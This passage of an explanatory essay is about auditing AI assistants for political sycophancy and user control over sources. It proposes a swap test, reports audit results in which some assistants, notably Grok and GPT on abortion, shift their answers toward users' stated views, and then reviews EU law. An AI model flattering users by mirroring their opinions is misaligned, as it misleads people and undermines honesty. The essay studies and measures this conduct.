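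For contested questions, the auditor should vary the user's stated opinion separately from the list of chosen sources. The invented figures below show the share of an answer's arguments that favour nuclear power.

| User's stated opinion | List leans for nuclear power | List leans against it |
|---|---|---|
| For nuclear power | 65% | 45% |
| Against nuclear power | 55% | 35% |

Changing the source list moves the answer by 20 points, which is what the user asked for, within limits. Changing the user's opinion moves it by another 10 points, which is flattery. An assistant that respected sources without flattering anyone would give the same answer for a given list whatever the user's opinion, so the rows would be identical.

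Two audits each cover part of this test. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* changed only the memory but measured only citations. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) varied the user's opinions but not their sources. He ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems. In each conversation, the user revealed a randomly assigned view through small talk, asked a direct question, and then pressed twice for a clear answer. The table shows the average positions on climate change, on a scale where 10 is the scientific consensus.

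| System | User revealed no view | User was strongly sceptical | User strongly accepted the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 10.00 | 9.98 | 10.00 |
| Claude | 9.84 | 9.82 | 9.94 |
| DeepSeek | 10.00 | 9.97 | 10.00 |
| Mistral | 10.00 | 9.97 | 10.00 |
| Gemma | 10.00 | 9.47 | 10.00 |
| Grok | 9.64 | 6.78 | 8.35 |

Four systems gave sceptics and believers almost the same answer. Gemma, an open model from Google, stayed close to the consensus when it took a position, but it took none in nearly half of its replies to sceptics. Grok moved much further from the consensus, and about a quarter of its answers to sceptics took their side outright. All six systems condemned Nazism, even to a user who sympathized with it.

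On abortion, by contrast, GPT's answers averaged 8.4 for strongly liberal users and 4.8 for strongly conservative ones, on a scale where 10 means legal in all cases. The other five systems usually declined to take a position. All six also adjusted their opinion of pineapple on pizza to suit the user. Since every system can adapt its answers in this way, Timoneda concludes that developers chose to keep answers consistent on other subjects.

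A full swap test would combine the two designs and apply them to commercial products. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) used a simple set-up that auditors could copy: new ChatGPT accounts, two with opposing political personas and a third with memory off, and a new session for every chat. Replacing the personas with source lists would be easy, but checking thousands of answers for changed facts would take much more work.

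### False balance, paternalism and who decides

Adding views can mislead people when one side is wrong. Under the definition that Poole-Dayan and colleagues take from Sorensen, an answer can count as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. The second condition allows any false belief that is popular enough. Poole-Dayan and colleagues reduce the problem by using questions that facts alone can't settle, but users often mix these with factual questions. For example, someone might ask whether a country should close its nuclear plants because they kill more people than coal. The assistant should correct the false claim about deaths and present different views only on the policy.

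Users may also find it patronizing to ask for three newspapers and get five others. This matters less if they asked for a boost, which leaves room for additions, than if they asked for a restriction. A restriction is an explicit instruction, so the assistant should follow it and add only a short notice. It also helps to tell users about any changes to their request. Bing showed people the neutral question it had substituted for theirs, whereas Leung and Urminsky's custom search engine changed the wording without telling anyone. The experiment required secrecy, but in a product it would take a decision away from users. Urminsky recommends that companies make it easy to switch between narrow and broad results, whichever is the default.

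People might ignore the added views or take them as a sign of bias. In the experiments on attitude extremity, people saw chatbots that challenged them as highly biased. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also found that models with higher coverage tended to be the ones that readers in an earlier study had found more politically slanted, with a correlation of −0.41. But they compared only seven models, so a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance. The experiment on ageing is more encouraging, since people found a broader chatbot answer just as useful as a narrow one. But ageing isn't a partisan subject, and nobody in that experiment had chosen the sources.

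The hardest objection to answer is that someone needs the power to decide which views are reasonable and which facts are settled, and in practice that will usually be the company that runs the assistant. Surveys can take some of this power away from the company, but a survey of Americans will reflect what Americans consider reasonable. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* suggests letting the set of reference views vary between groups, but someone would still have to define the groups.

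A company can also change its policy without telling anyone. Timoneda compared two releases of Grok on abortion. When it answered, Grok 3 mirrored both liberals and conservatives, while Grok 4.3 mirrored only conservatives. With refusals counted as neutral, the average position moved only from 5.1 to 4.7, so an audit that tracked only the average would have missed the change. Companies could publish swap-test results with each release, along with the list of facts they treated as settled, so that outsiders could at least dispute the list.

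### Does European law give users a choice?

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that this was the first such decision about an AI chatbot. ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, and the threshold for designation is 45 million. OpenAI must comply by January 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*.

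*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) lists the duties that now apply to ChatGPT's search function: risk assessments, measures to reduce the risks, independent audits, data access and public reporting. None of these gives users control over sources. Article 38 of the Act comes closer, because it requires very large search engines that use recommender systems to offer at least one option that isn't based on profiling the user. It is still unclear whether an assistant "recommends" the pages it uses to write an answer. Even if it does, Article 38 would only let people switch personalization off. That protects them from a filter bubble they didn't choose, but returns them all to the same default sources.

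The European Media Freedom Act gives people a more direct right to customize. Its Article 20, which applies from May 2027, lets them change the default settings of devices and interfaces that control access to media services. But it covers services that provide programmes, meaning television, radio and similar audio and video. It therefore seems to apply to a smart television's home screen, and perhaps to a voice assistant that chooses radio stations in a car, but not to a chatbot's choice of newspaper articles. For now, Europeans who want to choose the sources behind an AI answer depend on whatever settings the company offers. The Digital Services Act's audits and data access may indirectly help them more, if auditors use those powers to run a swap test on ChatGPT.
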